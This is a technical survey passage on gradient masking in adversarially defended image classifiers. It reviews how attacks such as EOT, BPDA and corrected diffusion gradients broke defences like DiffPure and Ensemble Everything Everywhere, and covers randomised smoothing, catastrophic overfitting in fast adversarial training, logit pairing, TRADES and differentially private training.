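The remedy in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and three co-authors had published in 2017. The attacker tries to raise the average loss over all the draws the model might make. Write $t$ for one random transformation and $T$ for the distribution it comes from. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so she can estimate it from $k$ draws:

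$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, L(\theta, t(x), y) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(\theta, t_i(x), y).$$

Suppose the true average slope for some pixel is 1, and the random draws add noise with a standard deviation of 10. PGD uses only the sign of the slope. Averaging $k$ draws reduces the standard deviation to $10/\sqrt{k}$, so the estimate has the right sign with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{k}/10)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$.

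| Draws per step | Chance of the right sign | Progress per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 8% |
| 100 | 84.1% | 68% |
| 400 | 97.7% | 95% |

The last column gives the expected rise in the loss as a share of what a perfect gradient would achieve, assuming that all pixels matter equally and the loss is linear. With one draw, 54% of the pixels move the right way and 46% the wrong way, which leaves a net gain of 8%. Progress is slow, but errors in different steps partly cancel, so an attacker can make up for few draws per step by taking many small steps.

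The original paper on stochastic activation pruning tested it with a single-step attack, which did neither kind of averaging. Using ten draws at every step, Athalye and colleagues cut its accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to zero at twice that budget.

Random resizing and padding has 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The 32.8% accuracy its designers reported came from an attack on a small fixed set of these. They called an attack on many more "computationally impossible". Their attack had overfitted, so its images fooled the model under the chosen patterns but not under others. EOT draws new patterns at every step and needs only a sample of them. It reduced the accuracy to zero. Athalye and colleagues object to limits on the attacker's computing time, since a model isn't more robust just because finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

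### When a random model counts as fooled

Robust accuracy, as defined for a fixed model, assumes one answer per image. A random model may classify the same altered image correctly once and wrongly the next time, so testers need a rule for deciding when an attack has succeeded. Athalye and colleagues also applied a strict rule to their own attacks, counting one as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten. The pruned network's accuracy still fell below 10% at a perturbation size of 0.031, and the resizing defence's accuracy fell to zero.

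An attacker may need the model to err only once. If the model errs on the attacker's image with probability $p$, the chance of at least one error in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is 5%, the chance is 40% after ten attempts and over 99% after a hundred. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, call this resubmission risk and argue that testing each image only once understates it. How many attempts a test should allow depends on the use, since a login system can block someone after ten failures but a spammer can send the same message indefinitely. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in these tests, and the choice can change a result by tens of percentage points.

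### Long chains of computation

A long loop of computation before the classifier can make the gradient too small or too large to use, even without randomness. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, about 0.00003 of it remains at the end, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows nearly 14,000-fold. Memory is often a more immediate obstacle, because the backward pass needs the output of every layer at every step, and for 100 passes through a large network these outputs don't fit on a graphics card.

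PixelDefend uses a generative model, which has learned what ordinary images look like, to replace the input with a more probable image nearby. Its designers thought an attack through the whole procedure would be impractical because gradients would vanish and the attack would need too much computation. BPDA avoids differentiating through the procedure by treating it as a function that returns its input unchanged, and this was enough to break PixelDefend.

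An attacker can also use reparameterisation to avoid differentiating the loop, $g$. She looks for a function $h$ that is easy to differentiate and whose output images $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, and then searches over $z$. Defense-GAN is open to this attack because it replaces each input with the closest image that a generator $G$ can produce. Athalye and colleagues used $G$ as $h$ and found images $G(z)$ that looked like the original digit but that the classifier got wrong.

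If an adversarial image is one that Defense-GAN's generator can produce, a perfect version of the defence would return it unchanged and misclassify it. The real version uses gradient descent to search for the closest image the generator can produce, and it often misses, so the attack using these images failed. A different attack, using BPDA, partly circumvented the defence. Some of Defense-GAN's remaining accuracy may therefore come from errors in its search.

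An attacker who wants the exact gradient can use checkpointing. She runs the loop forwards and stores only the image after each step. She then goes backwards one step at a time, recomputing that step's intermediate values and discarding them after use. This takes roughly the memory of a single step and about one additional forward run.

### Diffusion purification

Diffusion-based purification combines randomness with a long chain. A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove noise from images, and can produce new ones by starting from pure noise. Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean images before classification, in a defence called DiffPure. It first mixes the input with noise:

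$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of the image survives. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, 100 of them on CIFAR-10, and most steps add a little fresh noise. With a common noise schedule and pixel values from −1 to 1, the initial noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. That is five times the largest alteration allowed by a budget of 8/255. The hope is that the noise drowns the attacker's changes and the diffusion model, which has seen only ordinary images, restores an ordinary one. The classifier itself needs no retraining.

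DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 against AutoAttack. Nie and colleagues reported that it largely outperformed earlier defences, including adversarial training. In addition to BPDA, they used the adjoint method to compute a gradient through the whole process. This method solves a second differential equation backwards, so it needs little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.

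Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a shorter chain. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and a chain of that length fits in memory. They computed gradients through this surrogate, then tested the resulting images on the full defence. They also replaced AutoAttack with PGD and EOT, using 200 steps and 20 draws per step. Setting their figures beside the original one separates the two changes:

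| Gradient | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Shortened chain | 63.60% | 46.84% |

The top-left figure comes from the original evaluation, which used a different sample of images, so small differences mean little. But each change alone had little effect, while the two together lowered the figure by about 24 points. A tester who tried only one of them might have concluded that DiffPure had withstood a stronger attack.

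BPDA was the weakest attack, leaving 81.45%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to how much diffusion purifiers change even clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression change an ordinary image very little, so they can reasonably be treated as functions that return their input. Diffusion purifiers change it so much that BPDA's substitute derivative no longer resembles the real one.

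The accuracy of GDMP, a related purifier that uses the original image to guide the denoising, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under Lee and Kim's attack. They also tested two defences that do not use diffusion. DISCO's accuracy fell from 47.18% to zero. SODEF made its underlying classifier slightly easier to fool, with an accuracy of 49.28% compared with 53.69% for the classifier without purification.

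### Mistakes in the attackers' gradients

Several groups then used checkpointing to compute the full gradient, but their results disagreed. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, divided the chain into segments, added a loss that makes the purifier reconstruct intermediate images inaccurately, and reported 46.88% robust accuracy for DiffPure. Yiming Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, also used full gradients, with EOT, but reported 62.11%. *ADBM* (2024) suggested that some attacks with checkpointing may have used too few steps or random draws.

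Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined the implementations and found errors in the gradients themselves:

- A standard software library converts the time variable to another number format. If the checkpointing code does not do the same, the recomputed steps take place at slightly different times from the original ones. On one test image, this error grew over DiffPure's 100 steps until it was as large as the gradient.
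- Guided purifiers such as GDMP use the input image at every step, which creates extra routes by which it affects the result. Earlier attacks ignored these. Some of the routes also require second derivatives, which the software leaves out unless told otherwise.
- The code for *DiffHammer* ran the chain with small steps and then computed derivatives as if the steps had been larger.
- Most attacks averaged only 10 to 20 draws, while the noise in the gradient kept falling until about 64.

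The table shows DiffPure's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in successive evaluations. The figures for Liu and colleagues are the ones Kassis and colleagues quote.

| Evaluation | The attack succeeds if the model errs on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, adjoint gradients | one purification of the final image | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, shortened chain | one purification of the final image | 46.84% |
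| *DiffAttack* | one purification of the final image | 46.88% |
| Liu and colleagues, full gradients | one purification of the final image | 62.11% |
| Kassis and colleagues, corrected gradients | one purification of the final image | 48.05% |
| Liu and colleagues, full gradients | any of 20 purifications of the final image | 56.25% |
| Kassis and colleagues, corrected gradients | any of 20 purifications of the final image | 30.86% |
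| Kassis and colleagues, larger classifier | any of 10 purifications at any step of the attack | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues, larger classifier | a majority of 10 purifications | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, larger classifier | a majority of 128 purifications | 47.72% |

Under the original rule of one purification, the corrected gradients did no better than Lee and Kim's approximation, though they needed only 10 steps. With 256 test images, the sampling error is about three points either way, so figures of 46% to 48% are indistinguishable. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* cites another re-evaluation at 45.83%. The two rows with 20 purifications suggest that the corrected gradients made a large difference only where the earlier ones had been faulty. Kassis and colleagues also compared the surrogate with the exact gradient under a majority vote of ten. The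 surrogate left 43.75% accuracy and the exact gradient 39.45%, a difference of 11 images.

Much of the further fall to 17.19% comes from the stricter rule. An attack of 100 steps with ten purifications at each gives the model up to 1,000 chances to misclassify an image, and the first error ends the test. Some of those errors must be due to chance. The only baseline that Kassis and colleagues give for the test is that DiffPure misclassifies 11% of unaltered images when it purifies each of them once, which does not show how many would fail at least once in 1,000 tries. The rule is still appropriate for a spammer who can resend a message at will, but the 17.19% reflects both the attacker's skill and the errors the defence would make without an attack.

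Researchers also disagree about EOT itself. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging over all draws can mislead the attacker, because the gradients of draws that resist attack conflict with those of draws that don't. Their method concentrates on the vulnerable draws. With correct gradients, it reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 10.16% under the ten-purification rule, compared with 17.19% for plain averaging. Kassis and colleagues dismiss the gap as noise, though it is 18 of 256 images. Under a majority vote, the two methods differed by only three images on DiffPure, and plain averaging was clearly the stronger attack on GDMP. Averaging therefore seems adequate when the attacker has to fool most draws, and concentrating on vulnerable draws may help when one error is enough.

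### Purification in 2025 and 2026

The faulty gradients most distorted the evaluation of MimicDiffusion, a purifier from 2024. It builds its output entirely from noise and uses the input only as guidance, so all the input's influence passes through routes that ordinary software ignores when computing gradients. The original tests could not compute a meaningful gradient and gave a robust accuracy of 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivatives and reduced this to 2.73% when one failure among 128 purifications counted as a failure of the defence, and to 25.78% under a majority vote, which is worse than DiffPure.

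They also devised an attack for purifiers that take a majority vote. PGD tends to change each pixel independently of its neighbours, and the purifier's noise easily hides such changes. The new attack passes the image through filters that blend neighbouring pixels, with separate settings for each pixel, so its changes are smooth and spread over wide areas. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 with a vote of 128 purifications, and to zero on ImageNet with a vote of eight.

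These results do not lower the upper bound at 8/255, because the attack limits a measure of visible difference called LPIPS and lets individual pixels change by more than 8/255. The attack also reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure to 0.78%. It therefore exposes a weakness to another kind of alteration, which people can hardly see, but provides little evidence about whether the gradients at 8/255 were masked.

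*TARO* (2026) confirms that two standard diffusion purifiers fall to 0.0% under this attack, and proposes a new purifier that remained substantially more robust. The new purifier also remained robust to adversarial examples built on one of the standard purifiers, but this is weak evidence because a transfer attack can fail just because the two purifiers respond differently. All these tests come from the paper that proposes the purifier, and the results for DiffPure and MimicDiffusion are a reason to wait for an independent attack before relying on its reported robustness.

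Purification also may not work the way its name suggests. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* mapped how purifiers respond to small changes in the input, and found that they rarely restore the original image. More often they smooth the attacker's changes into a weaker but consistent effect. Kassis and colleagues argue, with a proof, that an attack through the purifier makes the diffusion model itself generate adversarial images. The proof establishes what the attack tries to maximise, but how far it succeeds within a given budget has to be tested by experiment. In experiments at 8/255, DiffPure still keeps up to 48% accuracy under a majority vote.

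### Ensemble everything everywhere

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan published *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* in 2024. Their defence makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and feeds them all to one network. It also attaches a small classifier to each of several layers and combines their predictions. At 8/255, they reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

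They had some reason to trust their gradients. When they started from a blank image and followed the gradient towards "cat" without any limit, the result had cat-like features. Robust models often behave this way, so the result suggested that an attacker could follow the gradient too.

The attack in the first re-evaluation, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, ran in several stages, and each stage mistakenly measured the limit on alterations from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. The final alterations could therefore be ten times the limit. Fort found the mistake, and Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) published corrected results in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Their new attack saved its images to disk, and a separate program checked them against the original defence.

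The corrected attack still broke most of the defence. Zhang and colleagues trained the models with the published code, which gave a somewhat lower starting figure on CIFAR-10 than the original paper, and tested 100 images per collection:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, built on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
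| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more draws, another loss and other adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

CrossMax combines the layers' predictions. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's other scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across layers. Finally, it reports the third-highest value among the layers for each class. This keeps one confident but mistaken layer from deciding the result. It also makes each class's output depend on only a few layers at any moment, so the gradient probably carries no information about most of the others until the ranking of the layers' values changes.

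In a copy of the model, the attackers replaced CrossMax with a plain average, which lets the gradient through every layer. They built adversarial examples on the copy and tested them on the complete defence. The examples lowered its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21 points. If CrossMax had made the model more robust, examples built without it should have failed.

The rest of the masking came from the random changes to the input. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found it full of sharp spikes. Fixing the random draws removed most of the spikes, and averaging over draws also smoothed the surface. The table understates the value of averaging, since EOT seems to contribute only about five points on CIFAR-10. The 500 steps of plain PGD had probably already averaged out part of the noise, and the final version used up to 100 draws per step.

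The cat-like images came from changes far larger than 8/255. A gradient can point in a sensible direction over long distances and still be useless close to the original image. Zhang and colleagues did not test the versions that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had combined with adversarial training, because those models were not public.

### Randomness with a proof

Randomised smoothing uses noise in a way that does not depend on an attack failing. The designer trains a classifier $f$ on noisy images. To classify an image $x$, she makes many copies, adds fresh normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and takes the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if $f$ gives the winning class to a share $p > 1/2$ of all possible noisy copies, the vote cannot change for any $x'$ with

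$$\|x'-x\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\|x'-x\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$.

The proof rests on the overlap between two clouds of noisy images, one around $x$ and one around $x'$. The attacker's change shifts the cloud, but most of the images in the new cloud could also have come from the old one. The winning class loses the most votes if the boundary of $f$ is a flat surface at right angles to the shift. Its share then falls from $p$ to

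$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|x'-x\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

and no other classifier with the same $p$ can lose more. This remains above one half as long as the change is smaller than the stated limit. The argument never mentions the gradient of $f$, so the guarantee holds even if that gradient is zero, wrong or impossible to compute.

The guarantee is often small. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is heavy noise, and all 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label. With 99.9% confidence, $p$ is then at least 0.993, and the limit is 1.23. If the attacker changes every pixel value equally, the guarantee covers changes of up to 5.7/255 on a CIFAR-10 image. On a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, it covers only 0.8/255, less than the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Using a hundred times as many copies would raise the limit by about half. More noise would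 also raise it, but only if $f$ can still recognise the picture.

In randomised smoothing the benefit comes from the vote. With enough noisy copies the result hardly varies from one run to the next, so hiding the random draws from an attacker adds almost no protection. Majority voting also helped the purifiers, though without a proof of robustness. In the tests by Kassis and colleagues on the larger classifier, GDMP's accuracy rose from 8.59% with one purification to 32.81% with a majority vote over 128. Part of this gain comes from removing errors that a single purification makes by chance. The vote took about 27 seconds per image on a large graphics card, compared with five for a single purification.

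A diffusion model can also be the first stage of $f$ in randomised smoothing, and the theorem then covers the purifier and classifier together. Kassis and colleagues did not attack these certified versions. They consider thousands of noisy copies per image too much computation for most uses, and point out that an alteration can be larger than the guarantee covers and still be invisible.

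## Gradient masking that arises from training

Training alone can make a network's gradients useless to an attacker, even if the design contains no rounding, random choices or long loops. This can happen without the designer intending or noticing it. The masking is then spread through the weights, so the attacker has no single component to replace with a smooth substitute.

### How training can defeat its own attack

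In adversarial training, the designer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst permitted alteration:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the designer's. As in testing, the designer has to use an attack $A$ in place of the exact maximum, and minimises the loss on its output:

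$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,A_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

The attack has the subscript $\theta$ because it uses the model's own gradient. Every change to the weights therefore changes the attack too.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that adversarial training allows two kinds of solution when the attack $A$ takes only one step, as FGSM does. The weights can make the model robust, or they can shape the loss so that one full step along the gradient produces a harmless input. They call the second solution a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not want.

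An example with a single pixel value shows the difference. Let $d$ be the distance the attacker moves it, from 0 up to a budget of 8, and compare three models:

| Loss at distance $d$ | Loss after one full step | Worst loss within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| $2d$ (undefended) | 16 | 16 |
| $d/4$ (robust) | 2 | 2 |
| $d(8-d)$ (degenerate) | 0 | 16 |

The slope of the third curve is $8-2d$. It is positive at $d=0$, so FGSM takes one step of the full budget to $d=8$, where the loss is back to 0. PGD with steps of 1 finds losses of 7, 12, 15 and 16, and stops at $d=4$, where the slope is zero. The degenerate model is as weak as the undefended one, but its training loss is lower than the robust model's.

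The definition of obscurity that Uesato and colleagues use gives a more general form of the problem:

$$\text{training loss} = \text{worst-case loss} - \text{obscurity}.$$

This objective does not favour a lower worst-case loss over greater obscurity. A researcher who tries several defences against a weak attack and publishes the one with the highest score may also be selecting for obscurity. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking, before any test, whether the attack would find adversarial examples if the model had them. With one-step training, the attack often would not find them.

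### One-step training on ImageNet

Alexey Kurakin and co-authors adversarially trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet, using a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The network resisted one-step attacks but not attacks with several steps. Because multi-step attacks transferred poorly between models, Kurakin and co-authors expected the network to be safe from attackers without access to its weights.

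Tramèr and colleagues tested this with a budget of 16/256. One of their attacks first moves every pixel value by half the budget, up or down at random, and then takes a gradient step with the other half.

| Attack | Accuracy of ordinary Inception v3 | Accuracy after one-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| One step, built on the network itself | 30.4% | 73.4% |
| One step, built on Inception v4 | 56.2% | 63.7% |
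| Random move, then one step | 20.0% | 35.2% |
| Two gradient steps | 13.7% | 41.7% |

After adversarial training, a one-step attack computed on a different network caused more errors than one computed from the trained network's own weights. Replacing the first step of a two-step gradient attack with a random step made the attack stronger against the trained network but weaker against the ordinary one. Close to the original image, the trained network's gradient was less useful than a random direction for finding adversarial examples.

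Further measurements support this explanation. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. This happened even though the gradient was longer on average after adversarial training (0.17, compared with 0.10 without it). Images built on the adversarially trained network were also less effective against Inception v4, leaving it with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 60.8% for images built on the ordinary network. Training had therefore made the attack produce weaker alterations, not just accustomed the network to a certain kind of altered image.

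Adding the random move to the training attack did not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits in this way. Its accuracy stayed above 90% against the attack used in training but was 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Designers kept returning to one-step training because it is cheap. Training with seven-step PGD needs eight gradient computations for every weight update, seven for the attack and one for the weights, while FGSM needs two. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, reported that one-step training could nearly match PGD training if the attack started from a random point within the budget. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten starting points:

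| Attack used in training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 min |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 7.9 min |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 min |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 min |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 min |
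| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 min |

The networks in the first and fifth rows had been fairly robust for part of their training, then lost all of that robustness very quickly. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one such collapse on test images in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). It occurred around the 23rd pass through the training set and took no more than one pass, or about 390 weight updates at the batch size Wong and colleagues used.

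| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. A value of 1 means the two directions agree, so FGSM finds the worst alteration, and a value near 0 means they are almost unrelated. For the loss $d(8-d)$ the average is exactly 0, because the slope is positive on one half of the range and negative on the other.

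The network's accuracy against FGSM, the measure that training was optimising, doubled just as the network lost its robustness. A designer who monitored only that figure would have thought the network had greatly improved.

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, found the same pattern in an overfitted network with 73.0% accuracy under FGSM, 0.0% under PGD and 2.0% under SPSA, the attack that uses no gradients. Another network, trained with FGSM at 16/255, classified 71.0% of unaltered images correctly but 88.5% of images attacked with FGSM at that budget. Accuracy was higher under attack probably because FGSM uses the correct label to choose its direction, so the network can learn to recognise the label from the alteration. When Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient for such networks, it rose sharply close to the image and then fell rapidly, much like the degenerate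 curve in the example.

#### Why the collapse happens

Wong and colleagues suspected that FGSM training fails because its training images lack variety. FGSM from the original image moves every pixel value by exactly the full budget, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on ten-step PGD examples with every pixel change pushed to the full budget, up or down. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the lack of smaller changes does not explain why FGSM training fails.

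They argue instead that a random start helps by making the alterations shorter. If the start is uniform within the budget and the step size is $\alpha = a\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{6}a^3+\tfrac{1}{2}a^2+\tfrac{1}{3}}.$$

With a random start and a step of 10/255, the typical perturbation is about 7/255. With a step of 16/255 it is the full 8/255, and training with that step collapsed in tests by Wong and colleagues. A curved loss is closer to a straight line over a shorter distance, so a shorter step is less likely to overshoot. In the example, a single step of 4 would have landed on the peak. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then used plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness. It gave 45.4% robust accuracy, against 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for the full step, with early stopping in all three cases.

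*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) concludes that the random start helps training recover once overfitting has begun, but also that it is not essential. In the paper's experiments, training used no random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network began to overfit. Training recovered each time, while the usual method with a random start collapsed after about 15,000 batches.

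A random start therefore only postpones the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the training images to the 70th. In the shorter runs by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, the random start raised the largest workable perturbation budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

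The collapse can happen even in a small, shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, small patterns that the network compares with each part of the image. One filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies pixel noise. Small random changes to the image therefore switched many of the network's units on or off, which changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the researchers could not trace the collapse to a single filter.

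Their measurements also suggest why the collapse comes late. A deep network with random initial weights had a gradient alignment of 0.85, so FGSM was a reasonable attack at first, and the network became somewhat robust. Once the weights could produce sharp local bends, the degenerate solution had a much lower training loss.

One-step training doesn't always end this way. Wong and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and calculated their exact robustness with a verifier, which does not depend on any attack. For perturbations of up to 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, robust accuracy was at least 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, the version with a random start collapsed after three passes and plain FGSM did not, the reverse of what they had seen on CIFAR-10. They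 did not repeat these compute-heavy runs, so the difference may be chance.

### Logit pairing and TRADES

Adversarial training can also mask gradients when the designer adds a term to the loss. Kannan and colleagues proposed adversarial logit pairing in 2018. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, it encourages a network to give an image and its altered version similar logits. In outline, the training loss is

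$$L(\theta,x',y)+\lambda\,\|z(x')-z(x)\|^2,$$

where $z$ stands for the logits and $\lambda$ for the weight of the new term. The network can satisfy both terms by being robust. But if the attack fails to find a harmful $x'$, both terms are also small, so the extra term increases the reward for weakening the attack.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the defence under the conditions its designers had specified, in which the attacker has full access to the model and chooses in advance which wrong class it should output. The defended model's accuracy fell to 0.6%.

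Kannan and colleagues also proposed two methods that take less computation because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of different unaltered images similar, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, concluded that both make adversarial examples harder to find without adding real robustness. Adversarial logit pairing did seem to help when combined with ordinary adversarial training, but by much less than its designers had claimed. They also found that the result of a PGD test depended heavily on its settings, so a weak test may partly explain the original overestimate.

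TRADES is a more surprising case because it is a standard method and uses a multi-step attack in training. Its loss adds a term for accuracy on the original image to a term, weighted by $\beta$, for the difference between the model's predictions on the original and altered images. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Li and colleagues showed in 2025 that TRADES can mask gradients, which makes the model appear more robust than it is. This happens only with certain combinations of batch size, $\beta$ and learning rate, so two laboratories could follow the same published method and only one of them get a masked model.

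Li and colleagues diagnose the problem by checking whether the attack has reached a point from which no small permitted change would raise the loss. In the example, PGD passes this check at $d=4$, where the slope is zero, but FGSM fails it at $d=8$, where the slope is −8 and moving back would raise the loss. Their remedy is to add random noise to the training images.

Other methods have shown larger discrepancies. Gomes compared eleven published defences under 25 steps of PGD and under AutoAttack, at 8/255. For nine of them, accuracy was one to eight percentage points lower under AutoAttack, but Adversarial Interpolation fell from 73.5% to 39.0% and Feature Scatter from 67.5% to 39.0%. Both networks were still considerably robust, so masking had inflated a real gain.

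Talluri also describes imbalanced gradients, a kind of masking that can occur even when each part of the gradient is correct. If the wrong class's term in a logit difference has a much larger gradient than the true class's term, the attack follows the larger gradient and hardly lowers the true class's logit. An attack that treats the terms separately did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences, so even a standard set of attacks can miss this kind of masking.

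### Differentially private training

Masking can also appear in a model whose designer was working on something else. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any single training example. The usual method, DP-SGD, changes the weight updates in two ways. It shortens each example's gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length $C$, then adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$. For a batch of $B$ examples, the update uses

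$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

Although this formula has no term for adversarial examples, a study by Tursynbek and colleagues found settings in which private models seemed more robust than ordinary ones. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, repeated the comparison on handwritten digits. With a small convolutional network, $C=10$ and $\sigma$ of 2 or 3, the PGD attack stopped improving after about ten steps and never fooled the network on every image.

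They then used the boundary attack, which needs only the predicted label. The table gives its success rate on the same network design when the total change to the image, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, is at most 1. The rows are in order of the noise $\sigma C$:

| $C$ | $\sigma$ | Noise $\sigma C$ | Success of the boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | – | 19.1% |
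| 10 | 0 | 0 | 17.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 22.6% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 26.6% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 6.5 | 51.3% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 13 | 86.9% |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 98.3% |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 93.6% |

The models in the last two rows, which were among those that had seemed to resist PGD, were the easiest to fool. Boenisch and colleagues blame an unfavourable combination of noise, clipping limit and network design. In these figures, the amount of noise explains most of the pattern, since the same clipping limit of 10 did no harm without noise. With $C=1$, even $\sigma=3$ raised the attack's success rate only to 26.0%.

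The private networks had more zero gradients than ordinary ones. In one layer, the nonzero gradients ranged from about −200 to 200, compared with −10 to 10 after ordinary training. Boenisch and colleagues also chose settings that kept accuracy fairly high but strongly masked the gradients. One of these models looked slightly more robust than the ordinary network under Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attack. Fooling it on every image took a change of 1.34, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary network. But the boundary attack fooled the same model on 95.3% of images with a change of at most 1.

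The second network design, a version of the older LeNet, showed no such plateau under PGD, though noise also made it easier to fool. These results show that private training can mask gradients, but they cover only two small networks and one easy set of images, so they do not show how often masking occurs in the larger models that organisations use.

### Remedies and their costs

Tramèr and colleagues designed ensemble adversarial training to stop a network from weakening its own training attack. In some batches the adversarial examples come from the network being trained, and in others from one of several fixed networks. Training cannot change the weights of the fixed networks, so it has to make the new network classify their adversarial examples correctly. The results for Inception v3 at 16/256 were:

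| Training | Accuracy without attack | One step, built on the network itself | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| One-step adversarial | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Ensemble, three fixed networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |

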